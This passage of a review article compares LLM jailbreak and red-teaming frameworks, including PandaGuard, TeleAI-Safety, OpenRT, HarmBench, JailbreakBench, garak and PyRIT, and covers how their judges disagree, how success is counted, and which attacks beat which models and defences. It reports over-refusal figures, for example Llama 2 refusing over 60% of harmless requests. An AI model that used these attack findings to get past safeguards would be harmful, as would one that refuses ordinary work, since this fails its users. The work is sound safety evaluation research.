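Part of the difference comes from the success criterion. The language-model judges graded each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. A detailed harmful answer graded 9 therefore counted as a failure, just like a refusal. The rule-based judge, which looks for refusal phrases, produced much higher success rates for the same responses.

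The choice of attacking model also affects results. Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for every attack that needed a language model to generate prompts. They argue that any remaining differences in performance "arise solely from algorithmic design".

Giving every attack the same attacking model is fair in one sense, but some attacks depend on that model much more than others. AIM is a finished template, so a weak attacking model doesn't affect it. PAIR uses its attacking model to write every prompt, and it did much better in Xu and colleagues' tests when that model was stronger. Llama 3.1 8B also has safety training and may refuse to write some attacks.

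The comparison therefore shows which method works best with one small attacking model, which is useful to know if attackers have little computing power. It doesn't show which algorithm is best in general. A tester could find out whether the ranking depends on the attacking model by running every attack with both a weak model and a strong one. PandaGuard's configuration files would make this easy to set up, although the extra runs would be expensive.

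### How far PandaGuard's judges disagreed

Shen and colleagues also scored the responses with four judges: the refusal-phrase rule, GPT-4o, a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.3 model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the rule and the language models was only 0.071 to 0.126. The three language models agreed moderately with one another. GPT-4o was the strictest, even though all three had the same instructions. The judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on malware and economic harm, where it is harder to separate educational material from dangerous help.

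Two judges can have a very low kappa even if they differ only in how strict they are. Suppose a strict judge passes 50 of 1,000 responses, and a lenient judge passes the same 50 plus 350 more. They agree on 65% of the responses, and chance alone would give 59%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.15. Much of the disagreement that Shen and colleagues found could therefore come from different thresholds for success.

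Kappa also can't show which judge is right. Shen and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human labels, but they plan to add human evaluation.

### TeleAI-Safety brings its own test set

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) combines a framework with a new set of 342 queries. The team works at the AI institute of China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company. The package has 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges. The team created one of the attacks, Morpheus, which adapts its strategy over several rounds of conversation, and one of the judges, RADAR, in which several language models debate the verdict.

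The queries come from four existing collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Following GuidedBench, Chen and colleagues kept only direct requests that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 refuse when no attack is used.

They then sorted the queries into 12 risk categories, including "Political Risk" and "Commercial Violations", based on Chinese law, a national standard for generative AI, and international security lists. These categories make the set more relevant to companies that have to comply with Chinese rules, but they may cause problems for judges such as Llama Guard, whose developers used different definitions of harm.

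Chen and colleagues tested nine closed and five open models. (The paper's conclusion mentions 17 models, but its results cover 14.) Claude 3.5 had the lowest average attack success rate at 11%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 21% and GPT-5 at 28%. The closed models averaged 32% and the open ones 42%, but the open models also faced four extra attacks, three of which often did well. On the 15 shared attacks, the open models averaged 40%, and Llama 3.1 resisted better than six of the nine closed models.

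Morpheus was the strongest attack on the closed models, averaging 69%, followed by Past-Tense at 45%. The same team built Morpheus, chose the queries and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The paper also suggests that training models to reason may weaken their safeguards, but its data don't support this. It cites attack success rates of 50% for DeepSeek-R1 and 31% for Llama 3.1, but these models also differ in size, developer and safety training. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had the second-lowest rate in the test, while Vicuna, which has no reasoning training, had the highest.

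### Nineteen judges and one average

To compare judges, Chen and colleagues had all 19 score the same attacks on Vicuna 7B. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Judge | PAIR | Morpheus | GCG | MultiLingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 94% | 56% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 92% | 91% | 20% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 18% | 95% | 67% | 16% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 29% | 62% | 10% | 95% |
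| RADAR | 2% | 18% | 11% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Mean of all 19 | 74% | 77% | 58% | 25% |

GPTFuzzer's classifier probably has trouble with MultiLingual because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers to English questions. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, rated almost no attempts as successful for most attacks. Most general-purpose language models put PAIR's success rate between 96% and 98%.

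The last row matches the rates for Vicuna in the paper's main results, so the published rates are averages over all the judges. Averaging can cancel out opposite errors, but these judges seem to measure different things. Twelve of the 19 gave PAIR a rate of at least 94%, and two gave it 2%. The published rate is 74%, and the nearest rate from any single judge is 84%.

Chen and colleagues present RADAR as an important step towards an objective "Ground Truth", yet RADAR scores their own attack, Morpheus, at only an 18% success rate, compared with 94% when GPT-5 is the judge. Depending on which judges are right, either the headline rates are far too high or RADAR misses most successful attacks. Human labels on a sample of the responses could settle the question.

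The AutoDAN column in the full results looks wrong. All 19 judges give the attack a success rate between 49% and 51%, including ShieldGemma and RADAR, which give very low rates to most other attacks. Such close agreement is unlikely given how much the judges' rates differ on other attacks, so a data-processing error seems a plausible explanation.

### Do the frameworks agree about defences?

Chen and colleagues tested their 29 defences on Vicuna 7B, the model that AISafetyLab's team had used. They name RA-LLM as one of the best. This is the method, called Robust Aligned in AISafetyLab, that refused 93% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues compared the defences only by attack success rate, so their ranking does not account for refusals of harmless prompts.

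AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety report conflicting results for Prompt Guard, a small classifier used as a filter. In AISafetyLab's test, it completely stopped all 13 attacks. In TeleAI-Safety's test, DeepInception still succeeded on 37% of the queries and AutoDAN on 30%. LAA's success rate barely changed, at 69% with the filter and 72% without it. The two teams may have used different thresholds or sent the filter different text, or one of them may have made a mistake.

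Results for paraphrasing are also mixed. It was among the strongest defences in PandaGuard's test, but Chen and colleagues found its effect limited, and in AISafetyLab's test it lowered the average attack success rate only from 61% to 38%. The quality of a paraphrase depends on the model that writes it, which could explain some of the difference.

The papers' results are more consistent for perplexity filters, which work well against GCG, an attack that adds strings of improbable text, and much less well against attacks in fluent language. With a filter, GCG's success rate fell to 2% in AISafetyLab's test and 3% in TeleAI-Safety's. Morpheus still succeeded on 55% of the queries according to TeleAI-Safety's table, although the paper's discussion gives 33%.

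### OpenRT runs attacks in parallel

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returned to covering only attacks, but aimed to include many of them. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had also taken part in EasyJailbreak, released it in January 2026. It has 37 attacks, including ten that use images and several in which a group of language models plans a conversation.

OpenRT separates the logic of an attack from the code that runs it. An attack receives a query and returns a standard record of the prompt, response, conversation and cost. A central program, the orchestrator, distributes the queries to many workers at once and collects the records. New attacks register under a name, so a configuration file can call them without changes to the core code.

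Running calls in parallel saves a lot of time. GPTFuzzer made 9,705 calls in the test on GPT-5.2. If each call took five seconds, running them one after another would take more than 13 hours. Divided evenly among the 25 parallel workers that Wang and colleagues used, they could finish in a little over half an hour.

When an attack crashes, the orchestrator also records it as unsuccessful and moves on to the next query. This is sensible for a long run, but a network error or a bug then lowers the attack's success rate just as a refusal would. This could have affected some of the published results. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.5% of the queries against Mistral Large 3, but never exceeded 21.5% on the other 19 models and scored zero on six of them. The models may really differ that much, but a separate count of technical failures would help readers tell.

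### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks in OpenRT

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on requests from HarmBench. Like PandaGuard's team, they used the same assistant model for every attack, but theirs, DeepSeek-V3.2, was much stronger. GPT-4o mini scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

The paper reports an average attack success rate of 49.14%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average at 13.44%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 22.94%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest at 72.46%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Although the paper says it evaluated all 37 attacks, its results cover 35 for models that accept images and 26 for the rest. The two attacks missing from the results altogether are both white-box.

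The paper's main conclusion is that fixed templates are becoming less effective, while attacks that adapt to the target still work. The results below (in percent) largely support this for the two best-defended models.

| Attack | Method | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | Fixed rules and templates | 7.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| DeepInception | Fixed story template | 15.5 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
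| Mousetrap | Chain of decoding steps | 97.5 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| RedQueen | Simple multi-turn scenario | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| PAIR | Rewrites after each failure | 38.5 | 13.0 | 93.0 |
| X-Teaming | Several models plan and adapt | 75.5 | 47.5 | 99.0 |
| EvoSynth | Several models write attack programs | 99.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

The old templates work nearly every time on DeepSeek-V3.2, so they have become less effective only where developers have trained against them. RedQueen's results show that a conversation of several turns is not enough by itself. Most of the successful attacks use the target's responses to choose the next step. Mousetrap is an exception, since it hides the request in a logical puzzle and needs no long conversation. It worked on nearly every request to GPT-5.2 and on none to Claude Haiku 4.5, so a tester who had only Mousetrap would badly misjudge one of the two models.

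PandaGuard, by contrast, had found old templates "surprisingly potent". It used a weak attacking model, which limited the adaptive attacks but not the templates, and most of the models it tested were older. Both findings could be accurate for the conditions under which they were made.

EvoSynth's near-perfect results need an independent check. Seven of its eight authors also worked on OpenRT, and the success rate depends on one small judge. If an attack can also query this judge during its search, it may optimize for responses that score well, whether or not they are useful to an attacker.

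Images were another weak point. MML, which splits an encoded request between text and an image, succeeded on 75% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, slightly more than EvoSynth. The model completely blocked many text attacks.

In the tables published by Wang and colleagues, the five models with the lowest average attack success rates are all closed, so their claim that closed models offer no real advantage goes too far. Some closed models did do badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, averaged 65%, higher than several open models.

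### Measuring more than success

OpenRT also reports token use, stealth and diversity. Token use varies widely between attacks. GPTFuzzer used 9.4 million tokens against GPT-5.2 for a success rate of 11%, while simple attacks such as FlipAttack used fewer than 200,000 tokens and reached 13.5%.

Wang and colleagues measure stealth by the perplexity of each prompt, assuming that natural text is harder to detect. FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text, had by far the highest perplexity, so an ordinary perplexity filter should catch it. But low perplexity only helps against that type of filter. A classifier could still recognize the fluent templates that other attacks reuse.

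Diversity is the average distance between successful prompts, which an embedding model first converts into lists of numbers:

diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

If two prompts mean almost the same thing, their similarity is near 1 and the pair adds almost nothing to the score. An attack with high diversity can reveal several weaknesses instead of repeatedly finding the same one.

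The measure fails when an attack has hardly any successes. Rainbow Teaming, which is designed to find varied prompts, scored nearly zero on GPT-5.2, and the paper says that it generated "virtually identical prompts". But its success rate there was only 0.5%, which would be a single success if the test had 200 queries, as the published rates suggest. The formula compares pairs of prompts and is undefined for just one, so the near-zero score probably reflects missing data.

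### Tencent tests the software around the model

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, treat jailbreaks as one part of a larger security problem. They work at Zhuque Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and published their report in June 2026. Their framework, AI-Infra-Guard, tests four layers of an AI agent and uses a different method for each:

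- For the servers and other infrastructure, it compares software versions with a list of known vulnerabilities.
- For the tools that an agent can call, a language model reads the code and descriptions and looks for flaws.
- For the agent's behaviour, an attacking model talks to it over several turns.
- For the underlying model, a jailbreak harness runs attacks on lists of harmful prompts.

The methods differ because each layer requires different evidence. A version number can prove that a server has a known flaw, but no simple rule can determine whether a model's answer is dangerous.

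The jailbreak harness extends DeepTeam, an open-source framework from the company Confident AI. One model creates or changes the attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges the answers. For each run, the user chooses a type of harm, an attack and a measure of success. Developers can add any of these three as a plug-in without changing the program's core. EasyJailbreak lets users swap the parts within an attack, whereas users of this harness usually swap the whole attack.

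The harness has at least 26 attack operators and 16 datasets with about 7,250 prompts, including 122 from a JADE collection. Two general safety datasets supply almost three-quarters of the prompts, so an average over all prompts mostly reflects those two datasets. Several of the operators are made for Chinese, such as one that splits characters into their components.

Yang and colleagues say that success rates from the harness are comparable across models. This is true if the tester uses the same prompts, attacks, settings and judge for each model. Plug-ins make all of these easier to change, so two companies using AI-Infra-Guard may still get figures they can't compare.

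The tests of agent behaviour partly solve the problem of unreliable judges. In one test, the attacker tries to make the agent open a web page that it should not have access to. The testers put a secret code on this page and count the attack as successful only if the code appears in the agent's reply, so nobody has to interpret the answer. In another, they hide an instruction in a document and check whether the agent's reply contains a particular marker.

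This works when a harmful action leaves a clear trace. It doesn't work when a prompt asks for dangerous instructions, because someone still has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that some agent failures require judgment. For example, a tester has to know what a user is allowed to see to decide whether an agent has shown that user someone else's data.

The behaviour tests also serve a different purpose from a benchmark. To save money, the attacker begins with mild attempts, moves to stronger ones only after a refusal, and stops once it confirms a type of flaw. This is a good way to find out whether an agent has a weakness, but it does not measure how often the weakness appears.

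### Larger catalogues, new tests

EasyJailbreak included 12 attacks, and OpenRT included 37 less than two years later. Each team also designed a new test.

| Framework | Queries in the main test | Judge | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | AdvBench | GPT-4-Turbo | Verdict under GPTFuzzer's instructions |
| AISafetyLab | 50 from HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | Verdict of "unsafe" |
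| PandaGuard | 100 from JailbreakBench | Language models and a phrase rule | 10 out of 10 from a language model |
| TeleAI-Safety | 342 of its own | 19 judges | Average of their rates (on Vicuna) |
| OpenRT | HarmBench | GPT-4o mini | 5 out of 5 |

Some of these changes, such as TeleAI-Safety's stricter choice of queries, were improvements. But the teams changed several conditions at once, so a reader can't use one framework's results to extend another's.

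Three of the teams ran the same ten attacks on Vicuna 7B without a defence, and their results show the effect, though they may have used different versions of the model.

| Attack on Vicuna 7B | EasyJailbreak | AISafetyLab | TeleAI-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92% | 50% |
| JailBroken | 100% | 46% | 12% |
| PAIR | 99% | 64% | 74% |
| GCG | 94% | 82% | 58% |
| MultiLingual | 94% | 36% | 25% |
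| GPTFuzzer | 93% | 88% | 72% |
| ReNeLLM | 77% | 72% | 47% |
| ICA | 51% | 24% | 11% |
| DeepInception | 29% | 70% | 68% |
| Cipher | 28% | 34% | 17% |
| Average | 77% | 61% | 43% |

DeepInception rose from near the bottom to third place in TeleAI-Safety's test, while JailBroken fell from joint first to second last. Greater strictness in the later tests doesn't explain these changes by itself, because it would lower all the rates and leave the order roughly the same.

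A difference in counting could explain much of JailBroken's fall. The attack produces several versions of each query, 12 in EasyJailbreak's recipe. A framework can count the query as a success if any version works, or score each version separately. If each of the 12 versions had an independent 20% chance of working, the first rule would give a success rate of 93% and the second 20%.

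## Toolkit, benchmark or scanner: EasyJailbreak beside HarmBench, JailbreakBench, garak and PyRIT

Papers on jailbreak frameworks often compare EasyJailbreak with tools that researchers built for other purposes. Four of the best known are HarmBench, JailbreakBench, garak and PyRIT, all developed mainly in the United States and Europe. Together with EasyJailbreak, they cover four kinds of tool:

- An attack toolkit, such as EasyJailbreak, shows whether a researcher can build and run a particular attack.
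- A benchmark, such as HarmBench or JailbreakBench, ranks models or attacks under fixed conditions.
- A scanner, such as garak, looks for known weaknesses in a system.
- An operator's kit, such as PyRIT, helps a red team run a campaign against a product. (A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its flaws.)

### HarmBench: a grid of attacks and models

HarmBench comes from the Center for AI Safety, the University of Illinois and several partners. Its team found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers and wanted to replace them with one.

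*HarmBench* has 510 "behaviours", or harmful things that a tester tries to get the model to do. Of these, 200 are standard requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 are "contextual" requests that come with background information, and 110 come with an image. The team wrote them by hand after summarizing the usage policies of four AI companies, and tried to leave out requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

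HarmBench's contextual requests are meant to cover harm that an attacker couldn't easily do with a search engine. To check this, one team member searched Google for 20 behaviours from each of three datasets, with a limit of 10 minutes. The searches found half of the AdvBench behaviours and none of HarmBench's contextual ones. One person's short search is weak evidence, but it suggests that a success on AdvBench often gives an attacker little new information.

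A test has three steps. An attack turns each behaviour into test cases, which are the prompts to send. The target model answers them, always picking the most likely next token. A classifier then checks each answer against the behaviour. For a behaviour y, an attack g and a target model f, the success rate is:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1 / N) × Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y), summed over the N test cases

Here xᵢ is one test case, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's answer up to T tokens, and c is 1 if the classifier finds the behaviour in the answer and 0 if not. HarmBench sets T at 512. Earlier papers had used different lengths, and the team found that answer length could change the ASR by up to 30% with a judge based on refusal phrases.

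For most behaviours, c is a Llama 2 13B model the team fine-tuned. It is supposed to count a clear attempt as a success even if the result doesn't work, such as malicious code with a bug, so it measures willingness to comply more than usefulness. The test for copyright requests is stricter. A program compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of the answer with those of the protected text, so the tested model has to reproduce the text itself.

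The team also tested candidate judges on three kinds of answer that are hard to judge: answers that refuse and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many judges from earlier papers made mistakes on these.

Running every attack on every model produces a grid of results. HarmBench uses 100 behaviours for development and reserves the other 410 for the final results, to stop teams from tuning their methods to the test.

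HarmBench also includes a method for training a more resistant model. GCG attacks the model during training, and the model learns to refuse the resulting prompts. GCG needs about 20 minutes to write one prompt, so the method keeps a pool of 180 prompts and continues to improve them as the model changes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for this kind of repeated safety training. However, the trained model improved less against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

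### JailbreakBench: stored prompts and a leaderboard

JailbreakBench, from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Each behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, used to test whether a model or defence refuses too much.

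JailbreakBench's most distinctive part is its store of attack artefacts. Each artefact is a file with the prompt that an attack produced for a behaviour, the model's response, the judge's verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries used. According to its website, anyone who submits an attack must include these files. Other researchers can then check a claimed success or try the same prompts on another model without running the attack again.

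Attackers using JailbreakBench run their own code and submit the finished prompts. They also state the threat model (white-box, black-box, or transfer from another model). They may not change the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer. The benchmark's library sends the prompts to one of four standard models, with random sampling turned off and a default limit of 150 tokens. A Llama 3 70B judge scores the answers, and the results appear on a public leaderboard.

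Chao and colleagues standardized the tests of defences "but not attack implementations", because they expected attackers to adapt their methods to each defence. A new defence that blocks an old prompt may still fail against an adapted one. The disadvantage is that an entry labelled PAIR describes only one team's version of PAIR, and a better version might succeed much more often.

JailbreakBench chose its judge by comparing six candidates on 200 attack responses and 100 harmless examples, all labeled by humans. Llama 3 agreed with the labels 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. JailbreakBench chose Llama 3 because its weights are public, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4.

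HarmBench's classifier agreed only 78.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 27%, with many of the errors on the harmless examples. This may be partly because the classifier checks whether an answer does what the request asked for. A helpful answer to a harmless question does, and HarmBench has no harmless questions. The lower score is therefore a reason not to move a judge to another benchmark, but it isn't good evidence that the classifier works badly on HarmBench.

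Without any added defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%. Llama 2's strong resistance to attacks thus came with many unnecessary refusals. But the benchmark's test for defences is easy to pass, since it flags a defence only if the model refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

Submissions may not use the official judge during the attack, so that they can't exploit its mistakes. The leaderboard's query counts can understate how many queries an attack took to develop and run. A random search attack averaged only two queries per behaviour on Vicuna, but this leaves out the queries its developers used to prepare the template and starting text.

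### garak: probes and detectors

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe *garak* (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), a scanner modelled on Nmap, which sends packets to the computers on a network and uses the replies to work out which services they run. The team came from the chip company NVIDIA, two universities and the start-up vijil, and NVIDIA now maintains the software.

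The basic unit in garak is a probe, a set of prompts or a small program meant to trigger one kind of failure. A generator is whatever garak is testing, which can be a model, a chatbot or any other software that returns text. Each probe specifies the detectors that should check the answers. A buff can change the model's settings or alter the prompts before they reach the generator, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them.

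The current documentation for NVIDIA's garak, an LLM vulnerability scanner, lists 21 groups of probes. Several test jailbreaks, such as "do anything now" role-play prompts and GCG. Others check for leaked training data, false claims, malicious code, or recommendations to install nonexistent software packages, whose names an attacker could use to publish malware.

By default, garak runs all its probes and asks for 10 answers to each prompt. For each detector, it prints a line with the total number of answers, the number that seemed acceptable and the failure rate. A "hit log" contains the prompts and answers that indicate a failure, for a security team to investigate.

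Some of garak's detectors are more reliable than others. garak can identify an invented package by looking up its name in the public package index, which leaves little to interpret. The detector for role-play jailbreaks searches for phrases that the prompt told the model to say, but a model could say the phrase and then give no harmful help, or give harmful help without saying it. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors recognize only issues that someone has already described. garak also has trained classifiers for problems such as toxic text.

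A higher failure rate doesn't always mean worse safety training. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, ChatGPT failed many more tests with encoded text than an older GPT-3 model. The older model was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, perhaps because it couldn't read the others.

Derczynski and colleagues argue that security testing should aim at discovery more than benchmarking. Attackers keep changing their methods, and developers may fix the known test cases without fixing the underlying weakness. What counts as a failure also depends on the product. A chatbot for novelists may reasonably write a threatening speech that a bank's chatbot should not.

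garak can group results under several published lists of AI vulnerabilities, and the same answers can produce different summary scores depending on the list. These summaries help testers decide what to investigate, but they are much less useful for comparing two models unless the tester uses the same garak version, probes and categories for both.

### PyRIT: managing a campaign

Microsoft's AI Red Team started PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, as a collection of one-off scripts. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that the team had used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilot products and Phi-3 models.

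PyRIT's basic unit is closer to an objective than to a prompt. A red teamer decides what the system must not do and then tries to make it happen, perhaps over a long conversation. The 2024 design has six parts:

- Datasets hold requests and prompt templates.
- Converters change a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it, encoding it or turning it into an image or speech.
- Targets are the places where prompts go. A target is usually a model, but it can also be an e-mail inbox or a web page that a model will later read.
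- Scorers assess the responses with a yes or no, a grade or a category.
- Memory stores every exchange.
- Orchestrators connect the other parts and decide what to send next.

Memory keeps both the original prompt and the converted one. This matters when a language model did the conversion, since running it again might produce different text. Memory also records the conversation, so programmers don't have to write tracking code for each new attack, and red teamers can export the record for the people who have to fix the product.

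For a multi-turn attack, the orchestrator gives an attacking model the objective, sends that model's message to the target, and returns the target's response and its score to the attacking model. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password across ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o writing the messages, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels one to four. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it doesn't include a success rate, and the team wrote a target and scorer specifically for the game.

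That is typical of a toolkit for red teams, which may need only one convincing example of a serious flaw and a record of how it happened. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, credits PyRIT with moving the company's red team from fully manual probing to automation-assisted testing. The paper adds that repeated automated tests help the team estimate how often a failure occurs, so PyRIT can also produce failure rates.

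### Versions and upkeep in 2026

garak and PyRIT are still changing quickly. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, dates garak 0.14.0 to February 2026, and AppSec Santa reports that version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for success rates. NVIDIA had released version 0.15.0 by June. NVIDIA's *garak* website describes the software as actively updated by the company and outside contributors.

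PyRIT reached version 0.11.0 in February 2026, according to AppSec Santa. An independent wiki's *PyRIT* page lists 20 releases by May and a new repository address. Microsoft's *release process* shows that the package now includes a web interface.

PyRIT's biggest recent change came in version 0.10.0. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the developers rewrote large parts of the package to structure attacks better and prepare for a scanning command, `pyrit_scan`. They also separated objectives from prompts, which earlier versions had stored as the same type of object. Code written for the 2024 design may therefore need changes.

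The two benchmarks have been much less active. *Expanding HarmBench*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that HarmBench's developers were not planning a follow-up. SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety* dates the last code change to about a year before May 2026, but also calls the project "actively under development". In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed JailbreakBench's last update as 4 April 2025.

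A benchmark should rarely change, because results are comparable only if the queries, settings and judge stay the same. But JailbreakBench's four standard models date from 2023 and early 2024, so an attack that beats them may not work on a current model. A scanner needs new probes to stay useful, but this makes results harder to compare across versions. A higher failure rate in garak 0.15.0 than in 0.14.0 could come from the probes rather than the model.

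### How the components correspond

The table below matches EasyJailbreak's parts to the closest parts of the other tools. "Within attack" means an attack may do this job in its own code, and a dash means the tool has no real counterpart.

| EasyJailbreak | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Behaviour | Behaviour and its "goal" | Within probe | Objective |
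| Seed | Within attack | – | Within probe | Prompt template |
| Selector | Within attack | – | – | Within orchestrator |
| Mutator | Within attack | – | Buff | Converter |
| Constraint | Within attack | – | – | Within orchestrator |
| Judge | Trained classifier or hash comparison | Llama 3 70B | Detector | Scorer |
| Recipe | Attack method | – | Probe | Orchestrator |
| Report | Attack-by-model grid | Artefact and leaderboard entry | Report and hit log | Memory |
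| – | Training defence | Five defences | – | – |
| – | – | 100 harmless requests | – | Harmless prompts in some datasets |
| – | Separate development and test sets | – | – | – |

Only EasyJailbreak's judge and report have clear counterparts in every other tool. No other tool treats selection and filtering as separate parts, even though HarmBench and PyRIT both include TAP, an attack that selects and filters prompts. A researcher who wanted to try TAP's filter in another attack could extract it more easily from EasyJailbreak.

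JailbreakBench has the most dashes in the upper rows because it starts after an attack has generated its prompts. It could therefore work well with EasyJailbreak. A researcher could generate prompts with one of EasyJailbreak's recipes and submit them to JailbreakBench for scoring.

Some of the matches are loose. A mutator, a buff and a converter can all encode a prompt in Base64, but EasyJailbreak's mutator produces a new candidate that the attack may develop further, while PyRIT's converter usually changes a message just before it is sent. A garak probe combines the harmful request with the method of asking, so a tester can't simply give an existing probe a new list of queries.

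### One query in five tools

Suppose an attack generates five prompts for a forbidden query. The target model always gives a harmful answer to the fourth prompt and refuses the others, and every judge labels the responses correctly.

- In EasyJailbreak, the user adds q to a file of queries and runs a recipe. The report lists q as a success and shows the prompt that worked. In a file of 100 queries, q adds one percentage point to the ASR.
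- In HarmBench, q is a behaviour and the five prompts are its test cases. One of the five works, so the ASR for q is 20%.
- For JailbreakBench, the attacker runs the attack elsewhere and submits only the fourth prompt. The judge confirms it, and q counts as one full success out of 100 behaviours. The artefact also records how many queries the search took.
- garak has no place for q until someone writes a probe with the five prompts. It then collects 50 answers, of which 40 are acceptable, and reports a failure rate of 20%. The hit log contains the 10 harmful answers.
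- In PyRIT, q is the objective. The orchestrator sends the prompts one at a time until the scorer returns "true" after the fourth. The red team gets a record of all four exchanges but no rate, unless it repeats the test.

EasyJailbreak and JailbreakBench score the query as a 100% success, while HarmBench and garak score it as 20%. Both scores are valid because, as with JailBroken, the rate depends on whether a tool counts successful queries or successful attempts.

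HarmBench and garak give the same figure here only because the model answers each prompt the same way every time. If the fourth prompt worked half the time under random sampling, garak's expected failure rate would be 10%. HarmBench turns random sampling off, so its figure would stay at 20% or fall to zero, depending on which answer the model is most likely to give.

Results would differ more for a model that complies with harmful requests only after a long conversation. PyRIT could find this weakness with a multi-turn attack, but a JailbreakBench entry has just one prompt for each behaviour, so the model could do well on the leaderboard and still fail in a red team's campaign.

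### Where the categories overlap

The four categories describe what people mainly use a tool for, but most of these tools can do more than one job. HarmBench includes working code for its attacks, so someone could use it as an attack toolkit by running only its first step. It also released the prompts that its attacks produced, which makes it somewhat like JailbreakBench's store of artefacts. Chao and colleagues at first wrote that HarmBench offered no such prompts, and later corrected this.

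EasyJailbreak is a toolkit, but it overlaps with the benchmarks because Zhou and colleagues used it to run a benchmark experiment and published a table of the results. They used one dataset and one final judge, but the software doesn't require other users to do the same. A user can load another dataset, change the judge and still accurately say that the results came from EasyJailbreak. It also has no reserved test set and no rules for submitting results.

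garak can generate new attack strings with GCG and AutoDAN, as a toolkit does. It also has a probe in which an attacking model reacts to the target's answers, although NVIDIA calls this a prototype and it tries only to produce toxic text. PyRIT is moving towards scanning with its new command. The independent wiki still recommends garak for a fixed library of probes.

Dou and Yang instead call HarmBench and JailbreakBench "static benchmark suites" and group EasyJailbreak with PyRIT as more modular systems. "Static" fits HarmBench's list of behaviours, but some of its attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, adapt their prompts to the target's answers.

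Some of the confusion arises because "HarmBench" can refer to the list of behaviours or to the whole procedure. Dou and Yang say they used 200 behaviours from HarmBench's validation set, which has only 100 according to HarmBench's developers. They also used different judging instructions and counted the top two grades on a five-point scale as successes. Because of these differences, their results don't belong in HarmBench's grid, even though the experiment uses HarmBench's requests.

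These tools can be distinguished by how much they fix in advance. JailbreakBench fixes nearly everything except the attack. HarmBench also fixes the queries, answer length and judge, and supplies standard versions of many attacks. garak fixes the content of each probe and its recommended detectors but lets the user choose which probes to run. EasyJailbreak and PyRIT fix very little, which is useful for developing an attack or adapting it to a product but a disadvantage when others need to compare the results.

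### Why two counts of attacks disagree

Two of the later Chinese papers include tables that compare their own frameworks with others. Shen and colleagues made one for PandaGuard in 2025, and Wang and colleagues made one for OpenRT in 2026. These are some of the attack counts:

| Framework | Count in the PandaGuard paper | Count in the OpenRT paper |
|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | 12 | 11 |
| HarmBench | 18 | 18 |
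| JailbreakBench | – | 4 |
| PyRIT | – | 9 |
| AISafetyLab | 13 | – |
| TeleAI-Safety | – | 19 |
| PandaGuard | 19 | – |
| OpenRT | – | 37 |

Each paper lists its own framework as having the most attacks. Neither includes garak, and the OpenRT paper also leaves out PandaGuard and AISafetyLab, although both came out well before it.

The difference for EasyJailbreak comes from its own paper, which gives both numbers. The other counts have more serious problems.

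Wang and colleagues say they count variants of an attack as one method. HarmBench's 18 attacks include three versions of GCG and two of TAP, so by this rule its count should be no more than 15. PyRIT's nine match a list in its 2024 paper, but one item is "Benchmarks", which is not an attack. The list was also more than a year old when the OpenRT paper appeared. JailbreakBench's four are the attacks whose prompts it initially stored, and it doesn't supply standard code for any of them.

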